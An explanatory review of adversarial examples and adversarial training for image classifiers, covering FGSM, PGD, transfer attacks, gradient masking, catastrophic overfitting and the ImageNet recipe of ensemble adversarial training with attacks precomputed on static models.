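# Adversarial training on attacks precomputed from other models

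## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and who the attacker is

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a label. Small, deliberate changes to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, can make it return the wrong label. Adversarial training trains the classifier on these altered images, each paired with its correct label.

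In the usual form of adversarial training, the developer computes new altered images throughout training, against the current state of the model. A variant uses images computed against other, already trained models whose weights stay fixed, so the developer can compute these images once, before training starts, and reuse them. The best-known version is ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues introduced in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) and tried on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. It mixes attacks on the model in training with attacks on several fixed models.

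### How small changes add up

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In that paper, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched numerically for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a wrong class of their choosing. They altered ordinary photographs almost imperceptibly, and AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, labelled them as ostriches.

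An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. Most work on images sets this limit as a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), the largest change the attacker may make to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a budget of 16 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 16. An altered image x′ is within budget if ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image and ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest difference between the two at any position. The budget is a convention, and real attackers need not respect it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defends it on the grounds that a model that fails against small per-pixel changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, although resisting such changes does not make a model safe in practice.

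A classifier with three pixels is enough to show why such small changes work. Suppose it computes the score

$$s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$$

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. For the pixel values (120, 80, 60) the score is 240 − 240 + 60 = 60, so the answer is "cat". The attacker has a budget of 16. Changing one pixel by 16 moves the score by 48 at most, which leaves it at 12 and the answer unchanged. But if the attacker lowers the first pixel, raises the second and lowers the third, each by 16, the image becomes (104, 96, 44) and the score 208 − 288 + 44 = −36. The answer is now "dog". Random changes are much less effective: of the eight ways to move each pixel up or down by 16, only two flip the answer.

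*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) generalises this. If a linear classifier has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, the attacker can shift the score by εmn (here 16 × 2 × 3 = 96). For a fixed budget, the shift grows with the number of inputs. A colour photograph 299 pixels square has 268,203 input values, so a barely visible change to each can add up to a large change in the score. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

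### Computing an attack

A network's loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the network with weights θ does on image x with label y. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. Each gradient computation takes a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute how the loss changes with each pixel.

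The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, uses a single gradient and spends the whole budget at once:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Applied to the three-pixel classifier, it produces exactly the image (104, 96, 44).

On ImageNet, with its thousand classes, FGSM often yields dull mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another. Step-LL, the single-step least-likely-class attack, aims instead at the label to which the model gives the lowest probability, written y_LL, and moves the image towards it:

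$$x^{adv} = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL}))$$

The forward pass that the gradient needs anyway also reveals which label is least likely, so Step-LL costs one gradient computation as well.

Multi-step attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, described the iterative version of FGSM, or I-FGSM:

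$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\}$$

Clipping moves any pixel outside the budget, or outside the range 0 to 255, back to the nearest limit. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by α = 1 per step and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. For a budget of ε = 16, that is 20 steps, each requiring one gradient computation. Repeating Step-LL in the same way gives Iter-LL.

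Projected gradient descent, or PGD, follows the same update rule but usually starts from a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used 7 steps per training image on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and 40 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Restarting from several random points multiplies the computation by the number of restarts. PGD has since become the usual attack for testing defences, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack.

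### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner problem is to find the perturbation δ, within the budget, that raises the current model's loss the most. The outer problem is to choose weights that keep the average of this worst-case loss low. Every attack described above approximately solves the inner problem. If the approximation is good, the trainer can compute the attack and update the weights as usual, using the perturbed image as a training image.

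A poor approximation would undermine adversarial training, since the model would train against perturbations milder than the worst case. Mądry and colleagues tested the approximation by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based search seldom misses a much worse perturbation. As Mądry and colleagues acknowledged, it does not rule out a rare, isolated one that this kind of search would miss.

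Solving the inner problem also makes adversarial training slower than ordinary training. An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass per image, and each attack step adds one more of each. Training on FGSM examples therefore roughly doubles the computation, the 7-step attack on CIFAR-10 multiplies it by about eight, and a 20-step attack would multiply it by about 21. The trainer also has to compute a new attack each time an image comes up, because the weights change after every training step and the previous attack was computed for an earlier version of the model.

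Developers have looked for ways to reduce this computation from the start. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples with a slow numerical search, so they kept a pool of them and replaced a random part of it as training went on. Goodfellow and colleagues developed a faster attack, FGSM. They trained an MNIST classifier on a loss that weighted clean images and FGSM examples equally, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) counts adversarial training among the few defences that hold up under serious testing, but adds that it still scales poorly with model size and lowers accuracy on clean images.

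### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attack computed on one model, called the source, often fools another, called the target. Szegedy and colleagues measured this transfer on MNIST. They computed adversarial examples on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, and a smaller network, with layers of 100 units, misclassified 20.3 per cent of them. The smaller network made no errors on images with random noise of greater magnitude. Attacks also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data, so shared training images cannot fully explain the effect.

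In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested whether attacks transfer between five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. When they allowed fairly large changes to the images, attacks computed on one network reduced another network's accuracy to between 5 and 39 per cent, depending on the pair. Attacks designed to produce one particular wrong label almost never produced it on another network unless Liu and colleagues computed them on several source models at once. Some of the resulting images also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial classification service, although the researchers knew neither its model nor its training data.

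The reason attacks transfer between models is less settled. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to perturbations that line up with the models' weights, which would be similar in models trained for the same task. Liu and colleagues found that this did not fit their ImageNet networks, whose gradients pointed in nearly unrelated directions. The networks' boundaries between classes did lie in similar places, which may explain transfer better.

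Transfer lets an outsider attack a model without seeing it, and researchers later designed attacks specifically to transfer well, as in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019). Defenders can also use transfer by training their own model on attacks computed on someone else's model.

### Four attackers

A claim that a model is robust means little without a description of the attacker. The most powerful attacker has the model's weights and can run PGD on the model directly, which makes the attack white-box. In Tramèr and colleagues' formal definition, this attacker also has the training data, the training procedure and the random numbers used in training.

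A second, weaker attacker gets no feedback from the target and can only train a local model, compute attacks on it and transfer them. In Tramèr and colleagues' definition, this attacker knows the target's architecture and how the developer trained it, including the architectures of any fixed models that supplied training attacks. The attacker can also gather new images of the same kind, but does not have the target's weights, its random numbers or its actual training set. The attackers in their experiments were slightly stronger because they used the target's training data.

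An attacker who can query the model has an intermediate level of access. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the probabilities change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can collect labels for many inputs and train an imitation of the model on them. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the two cases separately and notes that a cap on queries limits both. Attackers who transfer examples from another model and attackers who query the target are both usually called black-box, but the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attacker as one who can observe the model's outputs.

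A network's measured robustness depends heavily on whether the attacker has access to its weights. The CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3 per cent of clean images correctly. With a budget of 8, a 20-step PGD attack computed on the network's own weights reduced its accuracy to 45.8 per cent. Accuracy was 64.2 per cent against a 7-step PGD attack transferred from a separately trained copy, and 86.0 per cent when the copy had undergone only ordinary training. The last test alone would greatly overstate the network's robustness to an attacker who has its weights.

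The adaptive attacker differs from the others more in method than in access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. Any of the other three attackers can be adaptive. Carlini and colleagues hold that every evaluation should assume at least an adaptive attacker, following the cryptographic principle that a designer may keep a key secret but should expect the enemy to know the method. They add that a good secret is easy to replace and hard to extract. Weights meet neither condition well, since replacing them means training again and queries leak information about them.

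Standard attacks at their default settings are no substitute for adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence. Standard attacks can fail because of gradient masking, where a model's gradients mislead attackers although nearby adversarial examples still exist. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences. Most of the defences' designers had already tried to test against adaptive attacks, and no single strategy worked on all thirteen.

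### ImageNet in early 2017

Before ensemble adversarial training appeared in May 2017, the main attempt at adversarial training on ImageNet was Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). They trained Inception v3, a Google image classifier, on 50 machines for about 150,000 steps. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with Step-LL examples computed on the current network. They drew a new budget between 0 and 16 for each example, because a network trained at one fixed budget resisted only attacks at that budget. They avoided FGSM because a network trained on FGSM examples scored 87.0 per cent on them at a budget of 16 but only 76.6 per cent on clean images. FGSM uses the true label to build the perturbation, so the network could apparently infer the label from the perturbation.

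The training worked very well against single-step attacks. Accuracy on Step-LL examples at a budget of 16 rose from 29.5 to 73.9 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 points. The training gave almost no protection against multi-step attacks computed on the network's own weights. The adversarially trained network's accuracy on Iter-LL examples was 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for an ordinary network, and its accuracy on I-FGSM examples was slightly lower than the ordinary network's.

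Kurakin and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training on multi-step attacks. This required a lot of computation, did not make the network robust, and substantially reduced accuracy on clean images. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

Measurements of transfer made this failure look tolerable. Attacks were computed at a budget of 16 on one Inception v3 network, then tried on a second copy trained from a different random start and on the newer Inception v4. The transfer rate counts only examples that had already fooled the source model.

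| Attack | Error on source model | Transfer rate to second v3 | Transfer rate to v4 | Error on second v3, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| I-FGSM | 78% | 46% | 33% | 51% |
| Iter-LL | 100% | 13% | 9% | 32% |

The attack that was most effective against the model it was computed on transferred worst to other models. Kurakin and colleagues hypothesized that multi-step attacks overfit to the weights of one network.

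The evidence was less conclusive than it looked. In the last column, which includes images the network would have got wrong anyway, FGSM and I-FGSM are level, and only Iter-LL is clearly weaker. Working at about the same time, Liu and colleagues found that their multi-step attacks transferred poorly when the changes were very small, but transferred well, and better than FGSM, when the changes were large. Those larger changes averaged about 23 per pixel value, though, more than a budget of 16 allows, so the two sets of results did not directly contradict each other.

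Kurakin and colleagues concluded that poor transfer offered "indirect robustness against black box adversarial attacks". On that view, a network trained on fast single-step attacks was reasonably safe as long as its weights stayed secret.

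## Why the attacks are taken from a different model

About six months after Kurakin and colleagues reached their conclusion, Tramèr and colleagues attacked the same Inception v3 network with images computed on other networks and found it much easier to fool than Kurakin and colleagues had predicted. They traced the problem to the training, which had weakened attacks computed on the network itself but left it vulnerable to attacks computed on other networks.

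### Two ways to reach a low loss

Single-step adversarial training replaces the worst-case perturbation in Mądry and colleagues' formula with the result of one gradient step. With FGSM, the developer solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L\big(\theta, \, x^{FGSM}(\theta), \, y\big) \Big]$$

The weights θ appear twice. They determine how badly the network does on the altered image, and they also determine which altered image FGSM produces. If the network is flexible enough, two very different sets of weights make this loss small. One makes the network robust, so that no image within the budget causes a high loss:

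$$L(\theta, x^{FGSM}, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0$$

The other leaves harmful images within the budget but makes FGSM miss them:

$$L(\theta, x^{FGSM}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum.

An example with a single pixel shows how this can happen. Suppose the pixel's value is 100, the loss there is 2, and the loss rises by 0.1 for each unit of brightness. With a budget of 16, FGSM raises the pixel to 116 and the loss to 3.6. Now suppose the loss also has a kink at 100, less than one unit wide, where the loss falls as brightness rises. FGSM uses the slope at exactly 100, so it lowers the pixel to 84, where the loss is only about 0.4. The image with the pixel at 116 still has a loss of about 3.6, but training on FGSM examples will never include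 it.

This is gradient masking, and it does not show up in the training loss. Tramèr and colleagues compare it to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

### How weak the attack becomes

To find out whether this had happened on ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues examined Kurakin and colleagues' network and an Inception ResNet v2 that they trained in the same way. For 1,000 random test images, they compared the loss from Step-LL with the loss from a multi-step attack. They used the multi-step loss in place of the true maximum loss, which nobody knows how to compute for a network of this size.

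Step-LL reached 19 per cent of the multi-step loss on a standard Inception v3 and 7 per cent on the adversarially trained version. For Inception ResNet v2, the figure fell from 17 to 8 per cent. The paper's phrase "gets within 19% of the optimum loss" means that the attack attains 19 per cent of the optimum, not that it falls 19 per cent short. A higher figure therefore means a stronger attack.

An attack that reaches only 19 per cent of the maximum loss can still succeed, because the loss can keep rising long after the network's prediction has changed. Step-LL at a budget of 16 made the standard Inception v3 misclassify 69.6 per cent of images.

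The direction of the attack changed as well. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations averaged 0.13 on the standard Inception v3 and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one. On the adversarially trained model, a single step was therefore almost no guide to where a longer search would go.

The average size of the network's gradients grew from 0.10 to 0.17, so its loss had not become flat around each image. A flat loss would also weaken gradient attacks, but that would be a good thing. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images, they found that it curved sharply close to the image and that the gradient poorly matched the wider slope.

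Label leaking, in which the perturbation reveals the true label, cannot explain these results either, since Step-LL does not use the true label. To rule it out on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues computed FGSM from the network's predicted label, and the attack still lost most of its strength. The loss it caused, as a share of the loss from a multi-step attack, fell from 17 and 25 per cent to 0 in two convolutional networks, and from 49 to 16 per cent in a fully connected network, which stayed closer to linear. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) suggests that label leaking is partly a symptom of the same problem, because its networks classified attacked images better than clean ones even when the attack did not use the true labels. The paper proposes that this happens because a small step in the attack direction can lower the loss, as it does for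 the kinked pixel.

### Attacks from other networks do more damage

If training has only weakened the attacks computed from the network itself, attacks computed from other networks should fool it more often. Tramèr and colleagues computed Step-LL examples at a budget of 16 on five networks and tested each set on all five, using 10,000 test images. The table gives the percentage of images that each target misclassified. "Adv." marks the networks trained on their own Step-LL attacks, and "IncRes" is Inception ResNet v2.

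| Target | From v4 | From v3 | From v3 adv. | From IncRes | From IncRes adv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2 | 39.2 | 31.1 | 36.6 | 30.9 |
| Inception v3 | 43.8 | 69.6 | 36.4 | 42.1 | 35.1 |
| Inception v3 adv. | 36.3 | 35.6 | 26.6 | 35.2 | 35.9 |
| IncRes | 38.0 | 38.0 | 30.8 | 50.7 | 31.9 |
| IncRes adv. | 31.0 | 30.3 | 25.7 | 30.6 | 21.4 |

The attack computed on a network's own weights is always the most damaging one for the standard networks, but the least damaging for the adversarially trained networks. The trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6 per cent of the attacks computed on its own weights and 36.3 per cent of those computed on Inception v4, so an attacker using the same method did better without its weights than with them.

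The network and the standard Inception v3 both misclassify 22.0 per cent of clean images, and subtracting these errors makes the contrast sharper. Adversarial training cut the extra errors caused by the network's own attacks by about nine tenths, from 47.6 to 4.6 percentage points, but cut those caused by Inception v4's attacks by only a third, from 21.8 to 14.3 points. The training gave some protection against transferred attacks, but far less than a test on the network's own attacks would suggest.

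The columns help to distinguish whether a network had merely learned to recognise its own attacks or had come to produce weaker ones. If it had only learned to recognise them, its attacks would still fool other networks. Attacks computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 made Inception v4 err on 31.1 per cent of images, compared with 39.2 per cent for attacks from the standard version, so they had become weaker in general. An exception is that attacks from the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 worked as well on the adversarially trained Inception v3 as attacks from standard networks did.

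### Taking a random step first

If the misleading curvature lies very close to the image, an attacker who has the weights can avoid it by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea, called R+FGSM. It spends part of the budget, α, on a random step and the rest on a gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

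$$x^{adv} = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha) \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

The random term moves each pixel up or down by α with equal probability. With ε = 16 and α = 8, the kinked pixel first moves to 92 or 108. The slope at both values is the true one, so the gradient step then raises the pixel by 8, to 100 or 116 rather than 84. The attack still takes one gradient computation.

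The version based on Step-LL raised the error of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6 to 64.8 per cent, and that of the trained Inception ResNet v2 from 21.4 to 37.5 per cent. It also caused more errors than plain Step-LL on all three standard networks, though by smaller margins, which suggests that standard networks are somewhat uneven near their data too.

On the adversarially trained Inception v3, two gradient steps of Iter-LL produced an error of 58.3 per cent, less than a random step followed by one gradient step. For that network, a first step along the gradient at the image helped the attack less than a random step did. On the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, however, two gradient steps produced an error of 41.6 per cent, more than a random step followed by one gradient step.

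The random step helps only an attacker who has the weights. When Tramèr and colleagues transferred the randomised attack from Inception v4 to the adversarially trained Inception v3, the error rate was 31.4 per cent, compared with 36.3 per cent for ordinary Step-LL.

### Fixing the source

The degenerate minimum exists because the network's weights influence the attack. A stronger attack during training would make it harder to reach, at a high cost in computation. Tramèr and colleagues proposed to compute attacks on a static model instead. If θ₀ stands for that model's weights, the training problem becomes

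$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L\big(\theta, \, x^{FGSM}(\theta_0), \, y\big) \Big]$$

Changing θ cannot weaken the attack, because the altered images are computed on a different network. A kink in the new network's loss does not protect it from an image computed on a network without that kink, so training can lower the loss only by making the new network classify the altered image correctly.

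The argument has two weak points. First, it relies on transfer, and Tramèr and colleagues are generous when they call transferred attacks good approximations to the worst case. In their own table, attacks from Inception v4 fooled the standard Inception v3 43.8 per cent of the time, compared with 69.6 per cent for attacks computed from Inception v3 itself. Second, a network can do well on one fixed perturbation per image while remaining vulnerable to others within the same budget. The formula therefore rules out one false solution but doesn't guarantee a robust network. Tramèr and colleagues accordingly claim only that a low training loss implies better resistance to attacks transferred from some set of other models.

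Their measurements support the narrower point that static sources reduce gradient masking. In ensemble adversarial training, an Inception v3 network supplied some of its own training attacks and static models supplied the rest. When the network supplied about a third, Step-LL afterwards reached 13 per cent of the loss that a multi-step attack reached. When it supplied a quarter, the figure was 18 per cent, close to the standard network's 19. Two gradient steps also became more effective than a random step followed by one gradient step. The gradients were informative again, but informative gradients do not make a network robust, since the standard network had them too and was undefended.

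In *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018) saved copies of a network throughout its training, computed FGSM examples on each copy, and recorded the finished network's lowest accuracy on any of these sets. On CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, a network trained only on its own FGSM attacks scored 44.0 per cent at a budget of 8. Three networks trained with attacks from different sets of static, unrelated networks did worse against attacks from their own earlier copies, scoring between 35.7 and 37.4 per cent.

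Vivek and colleagues therefore used the saved copies as training sources, so they did not have to train separate models first. Their network's lowest accuracy was 65.4 per cent at a budget of 8 but 67.4 per cent at a budget of 16. True worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. FGSM must have missed harmful images, and the paper did not test the finished network with a multi-step attack. The paper's criticism of ensemble adversarial training is therefore better supported than the alternative it proposes.

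### A single-step method without a second model

Early evidence suggested that another model was necessary. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples computed from the network itself. It classified more than 90 per cent of such examples correctly but only 18.0 per cent of examples from a 20-step PGD attack.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that a slightly different random start could succeed. They drew the starting perturbation for each pixel uniformly from the whole budget, took one gradient step of size α, and clipped the result:

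$$\delta_0 \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon, \epsilon)$$

$$\delta = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\big\{\delta_0 + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \delta_0, y))\big\}$$

They tested CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8 with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts, computed on each network's own weights.

| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
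| FGSM from a random start | 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random start | 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start | 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Training took about 12 minutes with the single-step attack and 69 with PGD. The best single-step network was a few points less robust than the PGD-trained one, but it resisted an attacker with full access to its weights. Tramèr and colleagues had not achieved this on ImageNet with static source models.

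Gradient masking, a known problem with single-step training, could have made PGD overestimate robustness too. Wong and colleagues checked for this on small MNIST networks with a solver that computes exact robustness instead of searching for attacks. At a budget of a tenth of the pixel range, it verified 96.8 per cent of images for the network trained with FGSM and 96.7 per cent for the one trained with PGD. The check is conclusive for those networks, but the solver cannot handle networks as large as those used for CIFAR-10.

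Wong and colleagues also compared their method with R+FGSM on MNIST, using ten random seeds. Training on R+FGSM gave an average robust accuracy of 34.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so the result depended mostly on the seed. Starting from a uniform random point raised the average to 72.9 per cent. Also taking a full-sized gradient step raised it to 86.2 per cent, with a standard deviation below one point.

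They attributed the difference to variety. With α equal to half the budget, R+FGSM can change a pixel only by −ε, 0 or +ε, so the network never trains on anything in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tested this explanation and rejected it. CIFAR-10 networks were trained on PGD attacks modified to change every pixel by the full budget, either −ε or +ε, which removes the intermediate values. Their accuracy under attack was 50.6 per cent, against 50.5 per cent for ordinary PGD training.

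Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued instead that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation smaller on average. One gradient step assumes that the loss is roughly linear, which is more accurate over short distances. To support this, they dropped the random start and shortened the FGSM step from 8 to 7. With training stopped at the best point, accuracy under PGD was 45.4 per cent with the shorter step, compared with 45.6 per cent with the random start and 36.4 per cent with full-sized FGSM steps.

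### Sudden collapse

The zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A network trained on single-step attacks can become moderately robust and then lose all of that robustness within one or two passes through the training data (epochs).

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 per cent to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent. The cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. Before the collapse, PGD had never produced a loss more than 5 per cent above FGSM's. The network had been approaching the robust solution and then switched to the degenerate one.

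They reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which amplifies tiny differences between neighbouring pixels. Setting that filter to zero raised the similarity between nearby gradients from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined why training does not correct catastrophic overfitting. Pan saved a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches, along with a running average of its weights. Over one such interval, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80. Pan then moved step by step from the averaged weights, which were still robust, to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5 per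 cent of its level throughout, but robustness fell by about 70 per cent or more. No loss barrier separated the two sets of weights, and minimising the loss would barely push the network back towards the robust ones. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead likens the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response that a planted pattern triggers.

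A random start delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 from 6 to 9, and that accuracy under attack was zero at 10.

Several remedies for collapse still compute the attack from the network being trained. The simplest, which Wong and colleagues used, is to run a short PGD test on some training images after each epoch and stop when accuracy drops sharply. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes switching to PGD training for a few batches whenever a collapse begins, after which the network recovers. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty for disagreement between nearby gradients, which prevented collapse even at a budget of 16 but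 made training about three times slower than with FGSM alone. Pan resets the network to its averaged weights when robustness on held-back images drops by more than 8 points. None of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, but Pan notes that so few runs cannot rule out a collapse rate as high as 53 per cent. The reset also works only if the averaged weights are still robust, and it fails with plain FGSM training.

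*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods on the same network and schedule, testing them with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, Wong and colleagues' recipe averaged 43.1 per cent accuracy under attack, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs. The best single-step methods reached about 50 per cent. Multi-step PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.5 per cent but took more than twice as long. Training on attacks from static source models is therefore not the only way to avoid the degenerate minimum, at least on small images.

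On ImageNet, the evidence covers much smaller perturbation budgets than the 16 that Tramèr and colleagues used. Wong and colleagues trained ImageNet networks in 12 hours on four graphics cards, and accuracy under PGD was 43.4 per cent at a budget of 2 and 30.2 per cent at 4. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried a budget of 6, FGSM training with a random start collapsed after three epochs, but plain FGSM training did not. They had seen the reverse on CIFAR-10, and they lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet experiment with other random seeds.

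## How ensemble adversarial training was done on ImageNet and what it achieved

Tramèr and colleagues trained two Inception v3 networks and one Inception ResNet v2 on ImageNet, using attacks precomputed from other models that could change each pixel by at most 16 out of 255. Attacks transferred from models not used in the training fooled these networks much less often than they fooled networks trained only on attacks against themselves. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly.

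### The networks and their sources

Each network trained on attacks from two or three static models and from itself. The attack sources include ResNets, a widely used family of image classifiers. The number after "ResNet" in a model's name is its number of layers.

| Trained network | Static models | Share of attacks from the network itself |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50) | 1/3 |
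| Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50), Inception ResNet v2 | 1/4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 | 1/3 |

The sources for each trained network included a static model with the same architecture but separately trained weights. The paper calls the two Inception v3 networks "ens3" and "ens4", where the number is the total number of sources, including the network being trained, so "ens4" has three static models.

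Tramèr and colleagues tested the networks against attacks from Inception v4, ResNet v1 (50) and ResNet v2 (101), none of which had supplied training attacks. All three are closely related to models that had. Inception v4 is the successor of Inception v3, and ResNet v2 (101) is a deeper version of the 50-layer static model. The test therefore covers an attacker with a similar model, but it doesn't show how the networks would do against attacks from a very different kind of classifier.

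### The training loop

At each step, the trainer picks one source at random and uses it to alter half of the images in the batch:

```
given: static models S1, ..., Sn with fixed weights
       a new network M with random weights

repeat until M stops improving:
    take 16 labelled images
    pick a source G at random from {M, S1, ..., Sn}
    for 8 of the images:
        eps  <- random budget between 0 and 16
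        y_LL <- the label to which G gives the lowest probability
        x    <- clip(x - eps * sign(gradient of G's loss on (x, y_LL)), 0, 255)
    compute M's loss on all 16 images, using their true labels
    update the weights of M and leave S1, ..., Sn unchanged
```

Fifty machines ran the training loop synchronously, each on its own 16 images, and combined their results at every update. The optimiser was RMSProp, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. The learning rate started at 0.045 and was multiplied by 0.94 every two epochs.

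The Inception v3 networks converged after about 450,000 steps. At 800 images per step, that is 360 million images, or 280 passes through the training set, compared with 187 for Kurakin and colleagues' network. Tramèr and colleagues attributed the slower convergence to harder training attacks and a smaller batch, 16 images per machine instead of 32. They had to shrink the batch because they kept all the static models in memory and computed every attack during training. They could have computed the static models' gradients in advance. Inception ResNet v2 trained for 175 epochs, compared with about 160 for an ordinary network of that type.

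The paper cites Kurakin and colleagues for other details of adversarial training, so anyone repeating the experiment also needs their settings. They drew each budget from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, took the absolute value and allowed nothing above 16. The average budget is therefore a little under 6, and fewer than a third of the draws exceed 8. Most training attacks are thus much weaker than the test attacks, which use the full 16.

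Kurakin and colleagues also gave altered images less weight in the loss. For a batch of m images, k of them altered, they computed

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}} L \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{altered}} L\Big)$$

with λ = 0.3. When half the images are altered, those images supply 23 per cent of the total weight. For the first 10,000 steps they trained on clean images only. This was a convenience, since it let them start many experiments from the same partly trained network, and it had little effect on the results.

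They chose to alter half of each batch after trying other proportions. Accuracy on Step-LL examples at a budget of 16 was 65.8 per cent with 4 altered images out of 32, and 75.4 per cent with 16 altered images. Altering all 32 raised this by another 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.3 points. Mixing clean and altered images in every batch also mattered because Inception networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network according to their average and spread across the batch.

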